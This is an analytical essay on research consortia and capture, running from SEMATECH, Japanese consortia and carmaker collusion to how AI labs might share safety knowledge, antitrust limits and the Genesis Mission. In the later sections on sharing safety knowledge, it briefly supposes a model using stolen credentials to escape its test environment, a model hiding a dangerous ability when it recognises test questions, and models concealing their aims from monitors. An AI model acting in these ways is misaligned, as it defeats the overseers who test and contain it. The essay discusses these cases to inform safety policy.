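### From locked cabinets to common roadmaps

Rival firms have good reasons to share little with each other. A firm that reveals a better production method may lose its lead. A firm that pays for research its rivals can copy bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it is tempted to wait for someone else to pay. American chipmakers also feared antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that before SEMATECH, firms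 could not talk effectively about their work except at certain conferences.

Members were wary even after the consortium opened. William Spencer, its second chief executive, remembered an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", according to the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*.

SEMATECH's first plan required its members to be far more open than that. They intended to spend over 80 per cent of the budget in-house, building a chip factory and using it to develop manufacturing methods together. They planned one production line with memory technology from IBM and another with technology from AT&T. But some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. They also found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory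 at full volume.

In 1989 SEMATECH shifted its funding towards chipmakers' equipment suppliers. GAO attributes the change to an internal study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) attributes it mainly to members not wanting to share the production methods they competed on. The two explanations are compatible, because all the members needed better machines, and helping a supplier to improve one did not require them to reveal how they used it.

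SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991 (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). The shift lost the consortium some support. When LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left, they complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips into giving cash to equipment companies. One of the largest of these investments was $75 million in the equipment maker GCA, which eventually closed.

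Suppliers also worried that their secrets would leak to other suppliers through the consortium, so SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally let them keep the resulting patents and know-how.

Members gradually found ways to share manufacturing information as well. Each supplied about 50 performance figures for what SEMATECH called blind benchmarking. A company could recognise its own figures in the results but could not tell which rivals the others belonged to. CSIS describes a member that discovered it was paying more for electricity than anyone else and used the data to negotiate a lower rate. By the early 1990s the consortium was holding more than 200 meetings a year on manufacturing technology, where companies often learned that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

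Member companies lent engineers to SEMATECH, and these engineers passed on much of the knowledge. An engineer working on lithography, the printing of circuit patterns, also had to get the results to other members' lithography groups. Spencer thought companies had to send their best engineers and reward them when they returned, because otherwise those engineers would leave for a competitor.

SEMATECH also helped the industry write roadmaps, shared schedules of the technical advances it would need. These mattered most when every firm had to change at once. In the mid-1990s chipmakers were preparing for larger silicon wafers, and the new equipment was likely to cost more than $10 billion. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and found that the benefits of going first did not cover the cost. This time thirteen firms from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan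 joined a SEMATECH subsidiary to plan the change. They and a parallel Japanese group agreed to accept only two designs for the carriers that hold wafers, down from ten in the previous generation.

A similar roadmap for AI could be dangerous because it would help every lab build stronger models sooner. Labs could instead agree on a safety roadmap that lists the tests and security measures they would need before models reached particular levels of ability. Chip and software suppliers could then build the necessary tools in advance.

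SEMATECH's early rules on sharing knowledge would suit safety work badly. Members at first had exclusive use of equipment developed with the consortium's help for one year, and of its other knowledge for two. This gave firms a reason to join, but outsiders and equipment makers objected, and the consortium had dropped the strict versions of both rules by the mid-1990s. A safety consortium would have even more reason to help outsiders, because a dangerous model from a non-member could harm everyone. If it shared its results with them, it would need another way to make firms pay. SEMATECH charged members 1 per cent of their semiconductor sales, with a $1 million minimum that kept out small firms and a $15 million maximum that favoured large ones.

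### Less duplication or more research?

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending. Total spending should rise if a consortium commits firms to research that each would otherwise leave to the others, and fall if it lets them share work they had been doing separately. Irwin and Klenow argued that a government subsidy was justified only in the first case, since firms already have a private reason to save money by sharing.

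Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at 71 American firms, including six of SEMATECH's fourteen members, between 1970 and 1993. They estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1 to 1.8 per cent of sales, after allowing for a firm's age, its spending the year before, lasting differences between firms and changes across the industry. A reduction of 1.4 per cent of sales would have saved the members in the sample about $300 million in 1991. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the result fitted the sharing hypothesis much better than the commitment hypothesis, although they had not explicitly tested one against the other.

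Their model shows how modest joint research could save so much. Suppose fourteen equal firms each pay 1 per cent of their sales and the government matches the money. The consortium can then spend an amount equal to 28 per cent of one firm's sales. If each dollar of this replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut that research by 28θ per cent of sales. It still pays 1 per cent in dues, so its total spending falls by

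28θ − 1 per cent of sales.

A fall of 1.4 per cent implies that θ is about 0.09. Each dollar of joint research would have replaced about nine cents of research at each firm, or about $1.20 across all fourteen.

The estimate is shaky. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results. One reported reduction of about a percentage point was actually close to zero, though another, which gave more weight to large firms, was still about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years, their estimates varied widely with the choice of firms and method. They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending "somewhat". Flamm had earlier put the difference at about zero in a talk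 to the National Research Council.

Flamm and Wang also argued that members' research spending doesn't show their motives. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting a product of their own, and neither can afford to. If they split the preliminary work, both may go ahead, and total research will increase. A fall in spending doesn't rule out commitment either, because savings from shared work could hide an increase elsewhere. The most convincing sign that members valued SEMATECH is that they kept paying for it after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

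If four AI labs share one system for detecting deceptive behaviour in models, they avoid paying for it four times, but a flaw in that system could affect all of them. Chipmakers could accept this risk more easily because a faulty production method usually shows up in the chips, whereas a faulty safety method might appear to work until a model did something harmful. Labs could reduce the risk by sharing their results while continuing to fund several approaches.

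### Japanese consortia

SEMATECH is a single case, so it cannot show which features of a consortium matter. Japan had many consortia to compare. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) uses data on about 145 of the consortia that Japanese ministries sponsored between 1980 and 1992, those with usable data. It compares the number of patents members produced in each consortium's target field before, during and after the project with the number from similar firms outside it.

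Simple comparisons suggested that firms gained a lot from taking part in research consortia. When Branstetter and Sakakibara allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gain fell to about 5 per cent, measured by US patents. Patents measure useful knowledge imperfectly and do not measure safety.

Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies. Branstetter and Sakakibara scored each pair of firms from 0, for no technical fields in common, to 1, for the same mix of patents. Higher scores were associated with better results even in their strictest tests, probably because firms can learn more from work they understand.

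Consortia seemed to produce fewer patents when their members competed closely in the same product markets. This effect appeared in the broader comparisons, but it was not statistically clear in the strictest test, and its sign reversed in a smaller sample. One possible reason for it is that when a joint project cuts costs for all the firms selling a product, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, which leaves them little reward for their effort. Basic research produced consistently better results than applied research. Neither centralising the work nor the size of the budget made a clear difference, although the budget data were poor.

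Before 1990 the government usually assigned patents from joint research to the consortium itself. Members' patenting levelled off as the typical project was ending and then rose sharply, which suggests that firms held back useful discoveries until they could own them. In interviews, companies said they often ran their own parallel programmes when the joint technology looked commercially promising.

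Japanese consortia benefited most from having members that used similar techniques. Having members that sold to the same customers may have hurt them, but the evidence for that is weaker. Frontier labs use similar techniques and share many customers. They would probably cooperate best on problems some distance from a product, such as how to tell whether a model is concealing its aims. If the work began to produce something they could sell, they would have a reason to move their best people back to private projects.

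*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that frequent participation in consortia raised both firms' research spending and their research productivity, partly because more knowledge passed between members.

### Synthetic rubber

The US synthetic rubber programme of the Second World War went further than SEMATECH, since its members pooled their patents under government pressure. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the most important American rights because of its agreements with the German chemical company I.G. Farben. In the late 1920s the two had agreed to share research and stay out of each other's business, with Standard keeping to oil and Farben to chemicals. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, traces how the agreements gave Standard a share in German processes for making rubber. When war broke out in 1939, the companies divided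 the patents, and Standard took full rights for the United States.

On 19 December 1941, less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor, the American owners of synthetic rubber patents pooled them in the Rubber Reserve Company, a federal corporation. Time magazine credited nudges from the Justice Department for the agreement. Pooling the patents removed one obstacle, but the factories still had to be built. The government had planned to produce 400,000 tons of rubber by mid-1943, and the official in charge soon had to tell Congress that the plants would be at least several months late. American production of general-purpose synthetic rubber still grew from a few hundred tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1945.

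Solo argued that pooling weakened the incentive to invent, since a company that had to give every improvement to its competitors gained little by making one. This mattered less during the war because German chemists had already developed Buna S rubber, and American factories chiefly had to copy it, adapt it and produce it in quantity.

In AI, too, a pool could spread known security measures quickly, since labs would mostly be adopting things that already worked. It might do less for unsolved problems, such as how to make a model reliably safe when it is far more capable than people. If labs had to share whatever they found, they would need some reward for working on these problems, perhaps public grants or prizes.

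### What antitrust law allows

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 made ventures like SEMATECH less risky for American firms. Under the Act, a court must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, rather than condemn it automatically. Firms that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement pay only actual damages if they later lose an antitrust case over the venture, instead of the usual triple damages. By the end of 1995, firms had registered more than 575 consortia, according to Ham and colleagues.

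The Act covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research results. It does not protect firms that trade information about prices or sales that the research does not require. It also generally does not cover agreements that restrict the research members do outside the venture. SEMATECH never imposed such restrictions. Labs could therefore use the Act to develop a test for dangerous abilities together, but it would help them little if they agreed to stop training larger models.

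In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement of the second kind. They sued in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of other subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this will reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

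The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within hours. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

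The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together how fast to develop AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They accept that any lab may slow down by itself, and they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer argues that leaving AI safety to private agreements between powerful companies would itself be dangerous.

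Anyone bringing an antitrust case against the firms will have to show that an agreement existed, since four executives can support the same idea in public without promising each other anything. If there was an agreement, a safety motive may be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The court held that firms could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful, and left such exceptions to Congress. Enforcers also have a reason to be suspicious of joint research, since the Justice Department once accused American carmakers of using it to delay pollution controls.

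In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, and Huamani reports that Amodei did not think officials needed to take part. Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They could both be right, because labs can already legally share much technical safety information, while an agreement to delay training carries much more legal risk.

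The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about creating an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than legislation and could draw the line between sharing a test and agreeing on a release date. But it would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing, so companies might still want a statute before agreeing to a pause.

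In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent for guidance on information sharing. They said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. Much of what labs know about attacks on their models is similar.

### What AI labs already share

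Labs have shared some safety information for several years. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them and worrying new abilities. The forum resembles SEMATECH's meetings more than its factory, because members keep their own models and research programmes. It also relies on voluntary reporting, and a lab may be least willing to report embarrassing incidents.

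Direct testing goes a little further. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. They relaxed some safeguards so that the tests could show how the models themselves behaved. Neither company had to hand over its model weights. Each lab got a check by people who had not built its models, but customers were already using those models, so the results could not affect the decision to release them.

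On 5 December 2026 the two companies also coordinated the disclosure of a discovery with serious security consequences. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Both companies also moved up their own switch to newer cryptographic standards to the first half of 2027.

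Without merging, the companies gave the public a reason to replace old cryptography, and they did not explain how to break it. But other developers could still learn from the warning that frontier models can find weaknesses in this cryptography, and a lab that had not thought of looking for them may now do so. The warning was probably worth that risk, because organisations need time to change their systems.

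### Sharing safety knowledge without spreading capabilities

Safety knowledge is often hardest to share when it also makes models more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI follow human intentions. It later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A lab that published a similar advance today might make its rivals' models safer and their products better.

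| Knowledge | Use to other labs | Help in building stronger models | How labs could share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models and data centres | They can repair the same weakness | Very little | Immediately with each other, and more widely after a repair |
| Accidents and near misses | They can look for the same cause | Usually little, unless the report reveals training methods | With every lab and a government body |
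| Tests for dangerous abilities | They can compare models on the same scale | Some, because a lab could train a model to do well on them | General methods openly, with the questions kept to trusted testers |
| Ways to monitor and contain models | They can catch and stop harmful actions | Mostly indirect, by making stronger models easier to use | Widely, without details that would help a model or an attacker evade them |
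| Training methods that make models more obedient or honest | They can reduce harmful behaviour | Often considerable | Case by case |

Information about attacks and accidents is the best to share first. A report that a model had used stolen credentials to leave its test environment could help every lab check its own systems, and competitors would learn almost nothing from it about training a better model. The report should explain the cause, as Feynman did at Oak Ridge, so that engineers elsewhere can recognise it.

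Sharing tests requires more care. If labs use different tests for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, their results are hard to compare. But a common set of questions would show a malicious developer what to train for, and a lab could train its model to hide the ability when it recognised the questions. An outside evaluator could hold the questions and run the tests for every lab.

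Labs could also copy blind benchmarking. Each could report how many of its AI agents' actions it monitors, how long it takes to stop a training run and how many serious incidents it has had. A lab that was far behind would find out without having to admit it publicly. Anonymity would be harder to protect than at SEMATECH, because engineers could often guess which figures belonged to whom with only four or five labs taking part. An independent body could collect the data and give each lab only its own position and the average. It would have to leave out release dates, prices and plans for future models, because sharing these would help the labs coordinate commercially and could bring back the antitrust problem.

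## Capture by members and by the state

Firms that share technical knowledge can also use joint work to protect themselves. Capture occurs when a public body or joint project starts to serve the parties it should direct or regulate. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because officials who depend on an industry, or admire what it builds, may come to share its aims. Capture is hard to prove because a captured body and an honest one can reach the same decision. A record of what the parties agreed is good evidence, and better than suspicious timing or complaints from those who lost out.

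### SEMATECH's large members

Small chipmakers complained that SEMATECH served the industry's largest firms. The loudest critic, Cypress Semiconductor's chief executive T. J. Rodgers, told Congress that public money was helping big companies against smaller ones like his. The fees supported his argument, since annual dues had a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm selling $20 million of chips a year would have paid 5 per cent of its sales, while one selling $3 billion would have paid only 0.5 per cent. Firms that didn't join had no say in how the consortium spent taxpayers' money.

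In 1992, GAO interviewed executives of ten chipmakers outside SEMATECH, and most gave the minimum fee as their main reason for not joining. Critics also objected that many of the consortium's equipment contracts went to large suppliers.

SEMATECH and its supporters replied that better American equipment would help every chipmaker, since suppliers could sell it to anyone. This argument was unconvincing while members got a year's exclusive use of new machines, but became more convincing once the consortium relaxed that rule. The president of VLSI Research, which tracked the industry, defended charging for privileges on different grounds, telling GAO that companies would have little reason to pay if outsiders got the same benefits as members.

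The outsiders were less hostile than Rodgers. Five of the ten executives thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's position at least moderately, even though their own firms had gained little. Four said it could help them most by sharing information about its research or giving them access to its seminars and papers. GAO suggested an "associate" membership that would open parts of the programme to small firms, but was unsure whether lower dues would attract them.

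Large firms clearly set SEMATECH's agenda, as Congress had intended when it let industry lead. There is much less evidence that they used this power to hurt anyone. Of 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed, 23 said their relations with member companies had improved after SEMATECH adopted guidelines for working with them. The arrangement remained unfair because the public paid half the cost, but only firms that could afford the dues had a vote.

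In an AI consortium, the largest labs might favour safety tests that they already pass and that smaller developers cannot afford to run. Associate membership would let small developers see the tests in advance, but they would need votes to change them.

### PNGV and the fuel-economy rules

Since the 1970s federal law has required each carmaker's new vehicles to reach a minimum average fuel economy. By 1990 the standard for cars was 27.5 miles per gallon. Bill Clinton campaigned for president in 1992 on raising it to about 40. In September 1993 he instead joined the heads of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors to announce the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. Its most ambitious goal was a family car that got up to 80 miles per gallon, with a production prototype by 2004.

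The administration never raised the fuel-economy standard for cars. From late 1995 until 2001, Congress put a clause in each year's transport budget that barred officials from spending money on higher standards. The standard for cars stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon until the 2011 model year. While PNGV worked on the family saloon, buyers were moving to pickups and sport utility vehicles, which had a looser standard, and the average new vehicle sold in the United States became slightly less efficient during the 1990s.

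The evidence that PNGV replaced regulation is circumstantial. The partnership let the White House show progress on its fuel economy promise and gave the carmakers a reason to ask for more time. But Congress, where the industry and its unions had opposed higher standards for years, would probably have banned new standards without PNGV. If the partnership displaced a rule, it most likely did so in the two years before the ban, when the administration could still have issued one.

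PNGV made good progress on light materials, batteries and power electronics. Early in 2000 all three companies showed family-sized diesel-electric hybrids. General Motors' Precept reached about 80 miles per gallon and the other two more than 70. The National Research Council, which reviewed the programme every year, was impressed by the cars but doubted that companies could sell them at an ordinary price or make their diesel engines meet new pollution limits. None of the cars went into production, and in 2002 the Bush administration replaced PNGV with a programme on hydrogen fuel cells.

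Toyota, which PNGV had left out, began selling the Prius hybrid in Japan in 1997. Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, argued that PNGV's main effect may have been to alarm Japanese firms into moving faster, which then put pressure on US carmakers. If he is right, the programme worked partly because it did not include the whole industry.

PNGV did not prevent the government from raising the fuel economy standard while the research continued, but opponents of a higher standard used it as a reason to wait. Members of Congress who wanted to avoid regulating AI could also cite a joint safety programme as a reason to wait for its results. Congress could prevent this by setting a date on which binding rules take effect whether or not the research has succeeded.

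### Agreements not to compete on safety

Carmakers had worked together on pollution long before PNGV. In the early 1950s scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust, and the industry set up a joint research programme through its trade association. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association and the four main American carmakers, alleging that they had used the programme to hold back pollution controls.

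According to the complaint, the companies had agreed to share their pollution-control patents royalty-free, to announce and install any new device only on a common date, and not to compete in advertising a solution. The government also alleged that they had delayed particular devices, including one that sent gases leaking from the crankcase back into the engine to be burned. It said the companies could have fitted this device nationwide on 1962 models but agreed to wait a year.

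Such an agreement removes both competitive and regulatory pressure. Without one, the first company with a working device might win customers or at least public credit, and regulators could then point to that device as proof that the others could meet a stricter rule. If nobody goes first, regulators must rely on the industry's claims about what is possible.

Events in California support the government's account. A 1960 law would make exhaust controls compulsory there after the state approved at least two workable devices. The carmakers said they could not have theirs ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by independent companies, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers soon announced that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models after all.

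The case ended that October in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, but they agreed not to restrain each other's work on pollution controls or exchange confidential technical information about it. They also agreed to license the shared patents to anyone who asked. The case never went to trial, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

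The European Commission had firmer evidence against German carmakers in 2021, because the companies admitted the conduct. It found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had illegally limited competition in diesel exhaust cleaning from 2009 to 2014. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue generally makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills, which customers dislike.

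At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks, the distances cars should travel between refills and how much fluid they expected a car to use on average. Each company then knew that its rivals would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so.

The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not accuse the companies of colluding over the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, and it did not have to show how much extra pollution the agreement caused. That amount may have been small, since few drivers choose a car for how clean its exhaust is. The Commission also told the companies which cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and common quality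 standards for the fluid.

Labs could make a similar mistake with good intentions. If they agreed to run exactly five safety tests before releasing a model, rather than at least five, a lab that ran more would be breaking the agreement. Outsiders also helped in the American case, where independent device makers exposed what the carmakers could do. A consolidated project with a legal monopoly would have no such outsiders, so its regulators would need their own engineers to test its claims about what is feasible.

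### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

An overseer can also come to share the goals of the project it oversees. In 1946, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). On paper, its oversight was unusually strong. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee controlled nearly all legislation on atomic energy.

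The committee used its power largely to expand the nuclear program. Its members pressed for the hydrogen bomb, backed Hyman Rickover's nuclear submarines and tried to get the government to build power reactors when private companies seemed too slow. They also wrote the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability for a reactor accident at $560 million, most of it payable by the government. Utilities might not have built reactors without that cap.

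Several committee members represented states that depended on the programme, including Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, home of Los Alamos, and Henry Jackson of Washington, home of Hanford. Secrecy strengthened their position because other members of Congress knew too little to challenge them. The committee also helped to run the programme it oversaw, so the subtitle of Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal's 1963 study of the committee, *The Integration of Powers*, describes it fairly.

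Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could still object to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) when it wanted to. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers warned that too little was known to be confident that a fast breeder reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC allowed construction anyway and withheld their report. Senator Clinton Anderson, then the committee's chairman, protested, and in 1957 Congress made the advisers a permanent body whose reports on reactors had to be public. Anderson also disliked the administration's reliance on private power companies, so safety was probably not his only motive. But the reform lasted, and the same advisory body later pressed the AEC on emergency cooling.

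Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees. These had less expertise, but they did not all owe their importance to the same programme. A secret AI project would probably also report to a few legislators with security clearances, some of whom would represent places with large data centres.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

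The state can also pressure a company to loosen its safety rules for the state's own purposes. Anthropic had already relaxed its usual terms for national security customers when the Pentagon demanded an end to its remaining limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

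A customer may stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes, but the label also covered other companies' use of Claude in the department's systems. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government had punished it for its views and misused a law meant for security threats.

The two courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic posed a real danger. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in August, found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its model. The appeals court, which ruled for the department in September, found "ample support" for the department's decision. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.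 Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority had a point about reliability, since a commander needs to know in advance whether a system will refuse an order. But Anthropic had told the department what it would not allow. If openly stated limits count as a security risk, a company that wants government work has a reason not to set any. Anthropic made a similar argument in October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one of the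 two designations is unlawful and the other remains in force.

Officials can reasonably reply that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. The dispute is over who sets the limits, and a merger would change that. With several labs, the Pentagon could turn to another supplier and Anthropic could sell to other customers. In a government-owned project, officials would set the limits themselves, and researchers who objected could do little except resign. A private monopoly would instead give the company more power over the limits, because the Pentagon could hardly blacklist its only supplier.

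It is harder to tell whether the label has influenced other labs, because a company that drops a restriction to avoid trouble has no reason to announce it.

### The Genesis Mission Consortium

The Energy Department accepted Anthropic's help while the Defense Department was fighting the company. President Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), set up a national programme to speed up science with AI, and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The programme gives researchers access to federal data, supercomputers and AI models. The AI labs continue to develop their own frontier models separately.

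In December 2025, 24 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed memorandums of understanding with the administration (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*). The Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium the following February (*Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2026). Its administrator is TechWerx, an intermediary that the research institute RTI International operates for the department. The consortium matches partners, publicises funding and runs "member-driven" working groups on subjects such as AI models, data standards and computing.

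#### What the companies give

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The other six companies therefore account for about $400 million.

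These contributions differ from SEMATECH's cash dues because a credit worth $1 million at list price may cost the company that grants it much less, especially if it has spare computers. Nvidia will spread its contribution over five years and divide it among university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, but has not disclosed the split (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). Cloud providers are also among Nvidia's main customers. 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026) noted that computing power was scarce and expensive, and that it was unclear how the companies would reserve capacity for researchers.

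Google described an earlier pledge in more detail. In July, *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*, by two of its executives (Kohli and Narain, 2026), promised $40 million in tokens (units of AI use) and cloud credits. Researchers with Genesis awards would get Google's scientific tools, and tens of thousands of national laboratory staff would get its Gemini model for a year. Kohli and Narain reported that Gemini had already cut one laboratory's microscope calibration time from more than 90 minutes to about 13.

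#### What they hope to gain

After a free year, a laboratory that has built its work around one company's model must start paying, switch or do without. Software is often sold this way. In an interview for *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), an executive at the consulting firm Thoughtworks called the companies' contributions an investment and added, "then the revenue will flow". He also said the arrangement was less about money than about building something together. He cannot speak for Nvidia or OpenAI, but both clearly have a commercial interest.

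Contributors can also take part in research that the government funds. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Wilkinson found that the winning teams included more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profits. Nvidia also collaborates on several later awards.

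The department required large teams applying for one $293 million funding programme to include an industrial partner, so the large number of companies was to be expected and does not show favouritism. A better test would compare the success rates of applications with and without a contributing company, allowing for proposal quality.

There is no evidence that Anthropic's pledge was connected with its legal fight with the government. Anthropic made the pledge 13 days after losing in the appeals court, and a company in such a fight has an extra reason to be generous. But Anthropic had signed its memorandum the previous December, before Hegseth's demand.

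#### Published safeguards

Trump's order requires the energy secretary to set several rules for outside partners.

| Requirement | Problem it could prevent | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing | Special terms for a favoured company | Who checks that officials use them |
| Clear policies on who owns and can sell discoveries | A company claiming the results of public research | How to divide the rights |
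| Strict, uniform rules on access to data, and vetting of users | Theft or misuse of federal data | How outsiders would learn of a breach |
| A yearly report to the president, including the results of partnerships | Failures that go unnoticed | Whether the public will see it |

The Department of Energy has also promised that anything produced for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it should not depend on one company's hardware (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). If the department keeps that promise, laboratories will find it easier to change suppliers when the free credits run out.

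Most of these safeguards protect the government's data and property. The order has no rule on conflicts of interest within the consortium, such as one barring a company from leading a working group on standards that its own products must meet. Federal ethics and procurement laws still apply to officials. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thought the partnership terms unfair would have to rely on some other law.

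The government's dependence on the companies may matter more than any single rule. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that the order could not supply new money or legal authority, so the mission relies on Congress, other agencies and private partners. At a House hearing covered by MeriTalk, members of Congress questioned the mission's director, Darío Gil, about data privacy and whether the mission's partners were diverse enough.

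Nothing published so far shows that contributors have steered the consortium's decisions or used it to delay regulation. The consortium does not license frontier models, so companies cannot use their contributions to win its approval. That could change if Congress gave the Energy Department a larger role in regulating the models. The department's nuclear security staff began testing Claude for dangerous weapons knowledge in 2024. If the department could block a model's release, it would be judging companies whose free computing its scientists relied on.

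## Whether a joint project can stop

A government that can block the release of a model may still be unable to stop the project that built it. Large projects acquire staff, suppliers and political backers who want them to continue, and their leaders can often find a new purpose when the first one disappears. The Manhattan Project lost what many of its scientists saw as its main purpose months before it had a bomb, but it continued. SEMATECH, by contrast, gave up its federal funding once it had largely met its aims.

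### The bomb after Germany

Fear of a German bomb drew many scientists into the Manhattan Project. An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how far German physicists had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, wanted more proof, so the mission kept looking until the following spring, when it found a small German reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. Goudsmit later recalled telling an officer that the United States would now not have to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

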